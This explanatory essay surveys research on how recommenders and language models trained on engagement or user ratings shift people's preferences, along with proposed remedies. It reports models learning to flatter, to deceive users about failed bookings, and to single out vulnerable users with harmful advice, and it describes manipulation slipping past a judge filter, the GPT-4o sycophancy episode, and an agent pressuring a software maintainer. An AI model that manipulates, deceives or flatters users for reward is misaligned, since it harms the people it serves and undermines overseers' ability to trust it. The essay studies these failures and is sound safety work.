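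In their mathematics, a user's preferences at time t are a vector, u_t, and each item of content is a vector, x. Her engagement with an item is the product x·u_t. In the experiments, both vectors are directions on a circle, so engagement is 1 when an item points exactly the way her preferences do, 0 when it is at right angles to them, and −1 when it points the opposite way. She picks items from the selection that the recommender offers, called a slate, with probability

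P(x) ∝ (share of x in the slate) × exp(β x·u_t)

A larger β makes her choices less random. The method relies on this choice rule but not on any assumed rule for how u_t changes.

A neural network takes a user's history of slates and choices and outputs a probability distribution over her current preferences. The choice rule turns this distribution into a prediction of what she will pick from the next slate, and training adjusts the network until its predictions match the recorded choices. As with the video service's logs, this requires the network to track how preferences change.

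To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the designers simulate interactions in which it chooses the slates and the network predicts the user's choices. A second network estimates a user's initial preferences from her later behaviour. The designers can then simulate how her preferences would have developed if she had used another recommender from her first day, which matters if the existing recommender has already changed them.

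Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users because researchers can't observe real people's preferences directly, and so couldn't have checked the method's estimates against them. The users' preferences began around 130° on the circle and tended to move towards preferences that the users expected the feed to satisfy. Near 80°, and even more so near 270°, users chose less randomly, which made high engagement easier to achieve. The network trained on 7,500 histories of ten steps each. It predicted preferences almost as well as a calculation that used the true rule of change. It also correctly predicted how the preferences of a group of users would change under random recommendations, which had not been used to generate the training data.

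The prediction depends on having roughly the right choice rule. The network still worked with a moderately wrong rule, but its estimates were worse with a more inaccurate one. A wrong rule also made the network worse at predicting users' choices. A company can observe those choices, so it could compare several candidate rules by how well the network predicts choices with each. But different beliefs about a user's preferences can imply the same choices, and then her clicks can't show which belief is correct.

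### A penalty for leaving safe shifts

A forecast of how people will change doesn't say whether the change is bad. Carroll and colleagues do not try to define bad changes. They name a few "safe shifts", ways for preferences to develop that they think unlikely to cause much trouble, and measure how far a recommender's users depart from them. One candidate is no change at all from the user's initial preferences. Another is the "natural" shift that she would undergo with random recommendations, which stand in for having no recommender. (Whether natural change deserves this trust is a separate question.)

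The distance between the preferences that a recommender π produces and a safe course of preferences is

D(u^π, u^safe) = Σ_t E[ x_t·u_t^π − x_t·u_t^safe ]

Here x_t is the item the user chose under π. The formula compares her engagement with that item to what it would have been under the safe preferences. If the recommender has moved her preferences from 130° to 270° and she picks an item at 270°, her engagement is 1. Under her original preferences, it would have been the cosine of 140°, about −0.77, so this step adds 1.77 to the distance.

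The penalised recommender maximises engagement minus a multiple of the distance from each of the two safe courses. Write r for engagement under the user's actual preferences, r₀ for engagement judged by her initial preferences, and r_rnd for engagement judged by her natural ones. At each step, the objective is

r − ν₁(r − r₀) − ν₂(r − r_rnd) = (1 − ν₁ − ν₂) r + ν₁ r₀ + ν₂ r_rnd

If ν₁ and ν₂ are both one third, this is one third of r + r₀ + r_rnd. The penalty therefore amounts to scoring everything the user chooses by three sets of preferences: those she has now, those she started with, and those she would have had with random recommendations. Carroll and colleagues gave the three scores equal weight in training and used their sum to compare recommenders.

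In the main test, the recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, and the researchers calculated the scores from the true rule of change:

| Recommender | Actual preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
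| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, planning ahead raised engagement from 5.71 to 7.49 by moving users' preferences to a part of the circle far from where they began. The content users now chose would have had no value to them under their original preferences. The myopic recommender shifted preferences in the same direction, but less far.

With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender's sum rose from 6.33 to 16.05. Because the recommender was trained to maximise this sum, the increase mainly shows that the training worked, and that preferences can stay close to the safe courses while users still find things they like. The sum does not measure welfare. Actual engagement fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this drop slight, though a company might disagree.

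The penalised recommender even scored higher when judged by users' initial preferences than by their actual ones, which makes the "distance" from the initial preferences negative. The measure rewards choices that a person's earlier self would have enjoyed, not simply leaving people alone. Carroll and colleagues warn that a system that optimised only this term would actively try to keep people's preferences from changing.

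### The same model in other hands

A company does not know the true rule by which its users' preferences change, so Carroll and colleagues repeated the test with recommenders trained entirely on the learned user model. On the "real" simulated users, the penalised recommender had a sum of 15.52, nearly as good as before. The unpenalised one had a sum of 3.36, lower than the 6.33 of the recommender trained on the simulated users themselves.

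The user model is therefore as useful to a manipulator as to a careful designer. Using only old records, and without experimenting on anyone, the researchers produced a recommender that shifts people's preferences to increase engagement. They did this by leaving two terms out of the objective. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) considers designers who set out to change users, and discusses the argument that they could do so "for good".

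The model also overestimated the manipulative recommender's sum. Calculated from the model's estimates of users' preferences, the sum was 7.17, about twice the true figure. For the penalised recommender, the estimate was 15.15, close to the true 15.52. Perhaps the manipulative recommender took users into states that were rare in the records. The model still ranked the recommenders correctly, which is enough to choose between two candidates. But a company that released any recommender with an estimated score above some threshold could approve one that does much more harm than the estimate suggests.

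Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a long-horizon recommender would gain by shifting preferences, and they say that not every real setting will be like this. They also expect real people to be more complicated than their simulated ones. The method may also flag harmless changes. For example, a good recommendation might introduce someone to an instrument that she goes on to play for life. The penalty would count against that recommendation because neither her initial preferences nor random recommendations would have led her to the instrument.

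### Valuing an action through selected paths

The penalty still gives the recommender a reason to steer people's tastes towards the safe ones. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to build an agent that has no reason to steer people's tastes in any direction. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a good reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. A person's political beliefs are delicate, for example, because few people would trust an engineer to specify which beliefs a recommender should encourage.

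Let a be an action and Z the delicate variable, such as a viewer's tastes. An ordinary agent values the action by all its consequences, including those that work by changing Z. If Z_a is the course that Z takes after action a, and U is the total reward, the ordinary agent maximises

E[ U(a, Z_a) ]

A path-specific objective replaces Z_a with the course that Z would have taken after some default action, ā:

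E[ U(a, Z_ā) ]

The agent still counts the effects of its action on everything else, but it calculates as if the delicate variable, Z, would follow its default course whatever the agent does. In the causal influence diagram, this removes every directed path from the agent's decision to Z, so the agent cannot gain by controlling Z.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent whose task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gets the agent there late, for a reward of 1. A short path beside a river would get it there in time, for a reward of 10, but a person is standing in the way.

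| Action | If the person is on the path | If the person is in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | Reward of 1, and the episode ends | Reward of 1, and the episode ends |
| Take the short path | Nothing happens | Reward of 10, and the episode ends |
| Barge | The person falls into the river; no reward | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path, which earns 10. Suppose instead that the person's position is the delicate variable, and that by default it stays the same. When the agent evaluates pushing the person and taking the short path, it calculates as if the person were still standing there, so it expects the plan to earn nothing. It therefore takes the long path, which earns 1.

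The designers of this small world could have penalised the agent for barging. A penalty of 11 would be enough, because it would bring the total reward for barging down to −1. The path-specific objective produces the same behaviour without anyone having to set a penalty, which is useful when nobody knows how bad a given change to somebody's beliefs would be.

If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path, because the person's current position is the new starting point. Farquhar and colleagues also tested an agent that acts at random 10% of the time and so sometimes pushes the person in by mistake. After doing so, it took the short path. Its average reward was 1.43, or 0.9 after subtracting the fine of 11 for each accidental push.

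The same calculation would protect the gardening viewer. With her January tastes held fixed for the year, true crime is worth 30 minutes a day, or 10,950 minutes in total, and gardening is worth 14,600, so the service shows her gardening. If a friend gets her interested in true crime, the service calculates from her new tastes and shows her true crime instead. Unlike the service that scores programmes with a saved model of her January tastes, it gains nothing by holding her to the old ones.

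The designers can set the default by holding the delicate variable at its current value, using a rule for how it usually drifts, or simulating what would happen to it under a trusted policy, such as recommending at random. The default must not depend on the action the agent is considering, or the incentive to influence the variable returns. Farquhar and colleagues show that several earlier proposals amount to particular choices of default, including decoupled approval and the use of reward functions that an agent would have learned under a safe policy. Their version also covers delicate variables that directly affect the rest of the world, as tastes do. Many of the earlier proposals assumed that delicate variables have no such effects.

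This generality makes the remedy harder to apply. Beyond a single step, designers cannot in general learn from experiments alone what an action would have achieved if it had left the delicate variable on its default course, because nobody ever observes the action together with that default course. They can compute the result in a simulation, but this requires a model of how people change, much like the one that Carroll and colleagues learned from clicks. They also need to decide which variables are delicate, which is partly a moral question.

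### An agent without the incentive can still change people

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in the news service that Krueger and colleagues had built, with ten types of user and ten types of article. They treated users' interests as delicate but not their loyalty, because they thought a service may fairly earn loyalty by serving people well. The outer loop compared recommenders by how well each would have done if users' interests had followed their default course.

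Over 100 runs, this reduced how far users' interests had drifted by the end of training. All three kinds of default helped, and simulating random recommendations helped slightly more than the other two. Accuracy stayed about the same, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer.

But interests still drifted, because these simulated users always become more interested in whatever they see. Even a recommender that chose at random changed their interests somewhat. An accurate recommender changes them faster, since it keeps showing users the topic they already prefer. This also explains a failure of context swapping, which rotates learners through different copies of the environment. Swapping slowed learning at first, and interests drifted less. But it eventually made the recommenders more accurate, and interests then drifted more than they did without swapping.

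A path-specific objective guarantees only that the agent does not change people as a means to its reward. The agent may still change them as a side effect. Suppose true crime had held the gardening viewer for 41 minutes on the first evening, and gardening for 40. With her tastes held fixed in the calculation, true crime holds her for a minute more each day, so the service shows it, and her tastes change just as they would if the service had planned it. The penalty of Carroll and colleagues would not prevent this either. If random recommendations would have left her tastes unchanged, her changed self scores true crime at 50 minutes and her other two selves score it at 41 each, for a total of 132, while gardening totals only 120.

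Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a third property. A delicate variable is "stable" if actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the variable is stable. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, because people already think for themselves amid influences from many directions. They also note that stability could fail if the content that most interests someone, given her present views, would also radicalise her. Nobody knows how to prove that a variable is stable, though evidence from real users can show that it isn't.

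### What experiments on real platforms have found

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence recommenders have on preferences in practice. Researchers have since run large field experiments, most of them on political attitudes rather than tastes.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues switched consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and more untrustworthy content, but their polarisation, political knowledge and other main attitudes did not change significantly. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle, Thorson and colleagues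 reduced the amount of content that more than 23,000 users saw from like-minded sources by about a third. They found no measurable effect on any of the eight attitudes they had chosen in advance to test.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that ranking has a strong and quickly reversible effect on political attitudes. They are weaker evidence about slow effects, because the participants had used ranked feeds before, and three months without one might not undo effects that had built up over several years. Meta, which owns both platforms, had also made emergency changes to its ranking around the election. Bagchi and colleagues argued in 2024 that these changes reduced the amount of untrustworthy news in the ranked feed, so the comparison was not with the feed people usually see.

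An experiment on X suggests that turning a ranked feed on affects people differently from turning it off. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*) randomly assigned US users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one increased engagement and moved opinions on several current issues in a conservative direction. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. Neither switch significantly changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the other side. The ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. An experiment that only switches ranking off, as the one on Facebook and Instagram did, could therefore miss influence that the ranking had already had.

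Ranking can also change how people feel about the opposing party, at least when researchers choose the ranking for that purpose. Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, moved hostile political posts up or down in the X feeds of about 1,250 people for ten days. Warmth towards the opposing party changed by about two points on a 100-point scale. By contrast, *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) reports that slanted recommendations on an imitation of YouTube did little to change the policy attitudes of nearly 9,000 participants.

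An audit can show what a ranking system promotes, even where it can't show lasting effects. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed. The engagement-based ranking promoted emotional and hostile political posts, which users said made them feel worse about the other side. Users did not prefer the political posts the ranking selected. Engagement was therefore a poor proxy for what they wanted, whether or not the posts changed them.

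None of these experiments tested the effect of a longer planning horizon. They compared one feed with another, and a feed can change opinions even if no system planned the change or scored better because of it. A null result on political attitudes also does not rule out user tampering. Changing how someone votes would help a recommender maximise watch time only if her vote is connected with how much she watches, and the recommender might change her taste in programmes instead. A direct test would randomly assign people to two recommenders that differ only in how many days of future engagement they count. Researchers would measure people's preferences before the experiment and again months later by letting them choose from a selection that neither recommender had made.

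## Language models trained on people's approval

A chatbot can influence people more directly than a feed can, because it replies to what they have just said. If its developer trains it on users' ratings, the reward comes from the same people who read its replies. The paid raters in Wen and colleagues' study had told the model nothing about themselves, but a user may already have told a chatbot about her marriage, her debts and the answer she hopes to hear.

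Developers have good reason to want users' ratings, which are free, reflect whether customers are satisfied, and could help a model adapt to each person. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a language model learns from these ratings when some users reward bad behaviour.

### Training on simulated ratings

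Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Another language model played the users and rated each reply from the user's point of view on a scale of 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers collected new conversations and treated the best-rated sixteenth as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then adjusted the model to make replies like the thumbs-up ones more likely and replies like the thumbs-down ones less likely, and started the next round with the adjusted model.

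They used four settings:

| Setting | What happens | Variants | Starting prompts | Steps per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A user wants approval for something harmful, such as returning to drugs | 12 | 76,800 | 1 |
| Booking | The assistant tries to book a flight or a table, but gets an error that the user can't see | 4 | 12,800 | 2 |
| Advice | A user is unsure whether to do something risky | 8 | 25,600 | 2 |
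| Politics | A user asks a political question that hints at her own view | 4 | 12,800 | 1 |

That makes 28 variants and 128,000 prompts, all written by a third language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

At first, every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour. Before training, the model almost always behaved properly, although it sometimes gave harmful advice and already tended to agree with users about politics. Within a few rounds of training, it behaved harmfully in all four settings, and it became more extreme as training went on. It encouraged users to take drugs, steal and be violent. It told users that it had made bookings when it hadn't, or tried to talk them out of going. In a follow-up test of the therapy setting, the rate of harmful behaviour reached 100% on the most dangerous topics. Three sizes of another model, Gemma 2, also became much more harmful, as did models trained by a simpler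 method, in which they only imitated the best-rated conversations.

This training is model-free, so the model has to produce a slightly manipulative reply by chance before a good rating can reinforce it. Williams and colleagues were surprised at how quickly this happened, since the highest-rated replies were often ones that Meta's safety training had discouraged.

In the advice setting, influencing the user is a step towards a later reward. One simulated user asks whether she can skip a day of the medicine that stops her body from rejecting her transplanted organ. The trained model tells her that one missed dose probably won't matter much. The simulation then estimates how likely she is to skip it and draws her decision at random with that probability. If she skips it, she reports that she feels wonderful and tends to rate the next reply highly. A conversation's reward is the average of its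 ratings, so training favours a first reply that makes her more likely to skip the dose. The researchers wrote the happy outcome into the simulation and acknowledge that this part is unrealistic.

### Singling out susceptible users

Most people who ask a therapist about heroin would probably not give a high rating to a reply that encouraged them to use it. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of user. "Gameable" users gave high ratings to replies that approved of their harmful plans, and the others preferred replies that were kind but set limits. Each conversation began with notes about the user, like those a chatbot might store in memory. They described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

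Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to behave harmfully with them and properly with everybody else. In one example, a chef called Mateo writes that he has shouted at his assistant and snapped at his wife. The model's reply to this same message depends on the notes about him. If the notes describe him as independent, the model praises him for recognising the harm and offers to help him find the cause of his anger. If they describe him as gullible, it blames his staff and family and tells him to assert his dominance.

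Harm to gameable users hardly depended on how rare they were. In a forum post of the same title, the researchers suggest that the number of examples matters more than the proportion. A language model can learn about Paris even if Paris makes up less than 5% of its training data. Similarly, it can learn about a small group of users if it sees enough of them and can tell them apart from other users.

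How well it must tell them apart depends on the ratings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an approving reply gets 9 from a gameable user and 2 from anyone else, while a responsible reply gets 5 and 8. If p is the probability that this user is gameable, the approving reply scores higher on average when

9p + 2(1 − p) > 5p + 8(1 − p)

which means that p must exceed 60%. If half of all users are gameable, weak evidence is enough. If 2% are, the evidence must be about 74 times as likely to come from a gameable user as from anyone else. A note that calls the user gullible could easily be that informative, but a slightly needy tone could not.

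Williams and colleagues tried subtler evidence in follow-up tests, but with half of the users gameable:

| How gameable users differed | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| Notes showed that they liked red, while the others liked blue | It learned to target them faster than with notes about gullibility |
| No notes, but fairly clear differences in their messages | It also learned faster |
| No notes and only slight differences in their messages | It struggled in one step but had no trouble in two |
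| Identical first messages | 75% of conversations with gameable users were harmful, and 20% of those with others |

The model may have learned more slowly from the word "gullible" because it was more careful with users described that way. When users' first messages were identical, it could tell users apart only by how they responded, and it often misidentified them. Williams and colleagues expect the 75% and 20% figures to change with the proportion of gameable users. The result for a 2% minority therefore depends on how clearly the stored notes identify those users, and nobody has shown that it holds when the cues are faint.

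The finding also complicates proposals to adapt models to individuals. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that training on averaged preferences serves people with minority tastes badly. She lists psychological manipulation among the risks of personalisation and proposes to manage it by keeping some safety constraints the same for everyone. Williams and colleagues tested two ways of adding such constraints to training, and neither worked reliably.

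### Safety data and filters

They first mixed examples from two public safety datasets into every round. Even when these made up 75% of the training data, harmful behaviour fell only slightly, but the model did better on standard tests. The conference version of the paper by Williams and colleagues (2025) gives the scores, where higher means worse:

| Model | Adapting answers to the user's opinion | Adapting feedback to the user's opinion | Toxic text |
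|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

A developer who relied on these tests would have picked the model in the last row as the safest of the four, even though it still encouraged users to harm themselves. The tests also could not distinguish the model that targeted 2% of users from the original, because the test questions contained none of the notes that triggered the behaviour. One of the researchers told a reader that including users' notes in the tests would probably catch some of the harmful behaviour but not all.

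The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, judge each conversation and remove harmful ones from the training data. They tried giving the judge a general instruction, a list of principles, or a five-point scale of harm, and they also tried using the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best, and filtering failed in two ways.

In the therapy conversations, the judge recognised most of the harmful replies. By the end of training it was rejecting almost every conversation, yet the model still learned to give extremely harmful replies. According to the forum post, this may be because, among the replies the judge accepted, slightly more indulgent ones got higher ratings than slightly stricter ones, and the model extrapolated from that difference to replies the judge would never have accepted. If this is right, developers would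 have to remove every harmful example and also make sure that ratings of the harmless ones do not consistently favour those closer to harm.

In the booking task, the judge missed the problem even though it had access to the error messages and the researchers had specified that hiding errors from the user was deceptive. The filter stopped the model from falsely claiming to have made bookings, but the model learned to discourage users from booking at all. One user who wanted a film festival pass had mentioned worrying about the subtitles. The model agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested that he try a shorter film first. In the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll (2024) compared this to whack-a-mole. Each time developers detect and remove one kind of manipulation, the incentive remains, and a subtler kind may replace it.

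Reading a model's reasoning may not be a reliable safeguard. When Williams and colleagues asked a trained model to reason in private before replying, it nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. In one test, the prompt told the model that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die if he took methamphetamine, and the model concluded that the doctors were wrong. In rare cases it wrote openly about exploiting the user. The researchers had trained the model only on its replies, yet this distorted its reasoning too. They do not conclude that the model intended to manipulate anyone, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

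### What the simulation leaves open

All the users in these experiments were simulated. The researchers decided what these users would reward, made the booking tool fail every time, and used GPT-4o-mini for most of the judgements about harm. The results therefore can't be used to estimate how often chatbots manipulate real users. Williams and colleagues answer that their conclusion matters even if only a small minority of users are susceptible, and that such a minority plausibly exists. This is reasonable if a model can recognise these users and enough of them leave ratings.

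Conversations lasted one or two steps. The researchers also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable, and they saw no significant increase in harm. They think this reflects a weak training method, and they expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long conversations improve.

The experiment also provides little evidence about changing preferences. The gameable therapy users already wanted approval, so the model only had to identify them. Williams and colleagues therefore call the behaviour "feedback gaming" instead of "feedback tampering". They think "tampering" fits deeper and more lasting influence, such as a change in what a person values.

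### ChatGPT in April 2025

OpenAI has published two accounts of a case in which users' ratings may have contributed to a real chatbot's bad behaviour. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to the first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

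The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training. OpenAI rates a model's answers with several reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included more recent data and changed how the model used memory. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial separately, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI also said that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

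OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, but none of those it used to decide whether a model was ready for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users to compare it with the old one. These users liked it, and OpenAI released the update despite the testers' doubts, which it later said was the wrong decision.

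The A/B test was badly suited to finding this problem because it measured thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, signals much like the one OpenAI had just added to training. A model that has learned to please people at their own expense will score better on a test of whether it pleases them. The test can also act like the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' experiments and select for flattery.

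By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew something was wrong with the model. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours. OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release and to add tests for sycophancy.

In this case, a widely used chatbot became more sycophantic after an update that included training on users' ratings. It is unclear how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and has not published a comparison with and without them. OpenAI itself describes the cause cautiously. There is also no sign that the model planned anything. In their survey, Wang and colleagues place sycophancy in the shallowest of four classes of reward hacking, in which a model merely produces more of some surface feature that tends to earn high scores.

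In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with advice that users welcome at first but later regret. But a user who has come to depend on a chatbot's approval may still be very satisfied a year later, so a measure of long-term satisfaction would count that as a success.

### What flattery does to people

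In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how common flattery is and how it affects the people who receive it. They tested 11 language models on requests for personal advice. One test used 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's members had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models told them they were not at fault in 51% of cases on average. Across general requests for advice, models affirmed what users had done 49% more often than people did, according to the version published in *Science* (Cheng and colleagues, 2026).

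The 2025 preprint reports two experiments on the effects. In one, 804 people read about a dispute, imagined themselves as the person in the wrong, and read either a flattering reply or one that agreed with the forum's verdict. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot either to be sycophantic, at about the level of commercial models, or not to be. Participants then answered questions on seven-point scales:

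| Flattering model compared with the other one | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How far they felt in the right | +2.04 points (62%) | +1.04 points (25%) |
| Willingness to apologise or otherwise repair things | −1.45 points (28%) | −0.49 points (10%) |
| Rated quality of the replies | 9% higher | 9% higher |

People also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. The effects held across personalities, demographics and attitudes to AI. The flattering model mentioned the other person in the dispute and their point of view less often, which may explain the effects. The conclusions are the same in the *Science* version, which reports three experiments with 2,405 people in total.

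In each of the two preprint experiments, both groups received advice from an AI system, so we can't tell from the difference between them which system influenced people. The flattering model may have made people surer of themselves, or the other model may have talked some people out of their position. This is again the problem of choosing a baseline, and a group that received no advice would help to settle it. The participants also reported only what they intended to do immediately after the advice, and nobody checked whether they had apologised a month later.

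Still, these results come from real people, who gave higher ratings to replies that left them less willing to make peace. A developer who trained a model on those ratings would be rewarding that effect, whether or not anyone wanted it. Cheng and colleagues did not train a model this way, and Williams and colleagues did so only with simulated users. No single experiment has yet trained a model on real users' ratings and then measured how the model changed those users.

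*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found similar evidence in 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The study looked for exchanges that risked distorting users' view of reality, or leading them to judge or act in ways that weren't true to their own values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common in those about personal matters such as relationships. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more of this risk. The study measured the potential for harm in what users and Claude wrote, so it doesn't show how many users the conversations changed.

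### From flattery to changed preferences

Readers could easily mistake these studies for proof that AI systems already change human preferences. A model that flatters someone who enjoys flattery exploits a preference she already has. If a model makes her less likely to apologise after a quarrel with a friend, it influences a decision, perhaps by changing what she believes about the quarrel, but she may care about her friend as much as before. To show a lasting change in preferences, researchers would have to find that she wants different things weeks or months later, and that this would not have happened without the model.

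| Finding | Simulated users | Real people |
|---|---|---|
| Training on approval increases flattery | Shown by Williams and colleagues | Likely in GPT-4o, but OpenAI has not isolated the cause |
| A model influences decisions | Shown in the advice setting | Cheng and colleagues found changes in intentions |
| A model trained on approval learns to change preferences lastingly | Not tested, since no user returns after a conversation | Not shown |

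There is better evidence for lasting changes in belief. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with a language model that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The researchers had told the model to persuade people, and many readers will welcome the change in belief.

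Language models have also become very good at persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. This shows that a system can move people when persuasion is its task, but not that a system trained for something else would have a reason to try. Ability still matters, because training can reinforce only what a model is able to do, and a more persuasive model would gain more reward wherever training rewards influencing users.

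An agent can influence people who don't rate it. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an agent had put pressure on the maintainer of a real software project. An agent could do the same to anyone who stands between it and its goal.

None of this evidence shows a system using a world model to plan a change in real people's preferences. Carroll and colleagues came closest in 2022, when they trained a recommender on a learned model of its users, but those users were simulated. Language models may contain much of the knowledge needed for such planning, since they can learn what an evaluator will accept and which users want approval. Williams and colleagues' models used that knowledge within one or two steps. When the researchers tried ten steps, training was unstable and the attempt failed, so it is weak evidence that a better-trained model would not learn slower kinds of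 influence.

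## Which preferences should count when a system can change them

A path-specific objective can remove a system's reason to change people, and MONA can stop it from learning plans whose value its overseer doesn't see. Neither method settles which preferences the system should follow once a person's preferences have changed. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to forget that instruction and order her fast food. The assistant may have done nothing to change her mind, but it still has to follow either her earlier request or her present one.

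The choice is harder if the assistant did change her mind. Suppose its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than urging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly, without guilt, and is truly satisfied. When she made the original request, she might have been horrified by this outcome.

### When no plan suits every version of a person

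The DR-MDP, with its separate reward function R_θ for each cognitive state θ, gives this disagreement a precise form. A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it earns the highest expected total when a person in state θ judges every step, including the steps at which she would be in some other state. A situation is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is optimal with respect to every state of mind that some policy could produce. In symbols, there is no policy π such that, for every θ,

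π ∈ argmax_π′ E_π′ [ Σ_t R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ]

Bob's case is ambiguous because natural Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, while influenced Bob wants it always to show them.

A situation can also be normatively ambiguous when the disagreement is much milder and there isn't much of a dilemma. In another example from the paper, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI system could persuade Taylor of either. The undecided Taylor likes both plans equally, Taylor the cook prefers cooking, and Taylor the teacher prefers teaching, so no plan is best for all three. But all three agree that staying undecided would be worst.

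Carroll and colleagues doubt that designers can look past such disagreements to what the person really wants. Designers would need either a correct account of every bias in her feedback, or feedback that she gave while free of bias. The usual assumption that people are Boltzmann rational is clearly false, and earlier research has shown that learning human biases is impossible in general. Some philosophers and AI researchers would instead rely on what she would want if she were calm and fully informed, but nobody can put her in that state and ask.

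### Eight possible objectives

Designers therefore have to choose which of a person's states of mind to use when scoring each step. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing. In the table, R_θ(t) is the score that a person in state θ gives to step t. Her state is θ₀ at the start, θ_t at step t and θ_H at the end. P_noop is a probability when the system does nothing.

| Objective | What the system maximises | Idea behind it | How it can fail |
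|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Σ_t R_θ_t(t) | The person living through a moment should judge it | The system gains by turning her into someone who gives higher scores |
| Final | Σ_t R_θ_H(t) | People judge best in hindsight | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial | Σ_t R_θ₀(t) | If later changes don't count, the system has no reason to cause them | It can lock her preferences in or push her away from them |
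| Natural-shift | Σ_t Σ_θ P_noop(θ_t = θ) R_θ(t) | Her preferences as they would have developed without the system should judge | It gives up on improving her natural course, and can still push her off it |
| Constrained | Σ_t R_θ_t(t), using only policies under which her states of mind have the same probabilities as under inaction | With influence forbidden, the system can safely serve her as she is | Inaction may be almost all that remains |
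| Myopic | R_θ_t(t) at each step, ignoring later steps | A system that ignores the future cannot plan to change her | It allows influence that pays off in one step, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged | Σ_t R_θ*(t) | One state of mind, θ*, judges correctly | Somebody has to choose θ*, and the system can still push her away from it |
| ParetoUD | No total: the policy must score at least as high as inaction for every θ, and no other such policy may be better for one θ and worse for none | The system should act only if every version of her is at least as well off | Inaction may be the only policy that qualifies |

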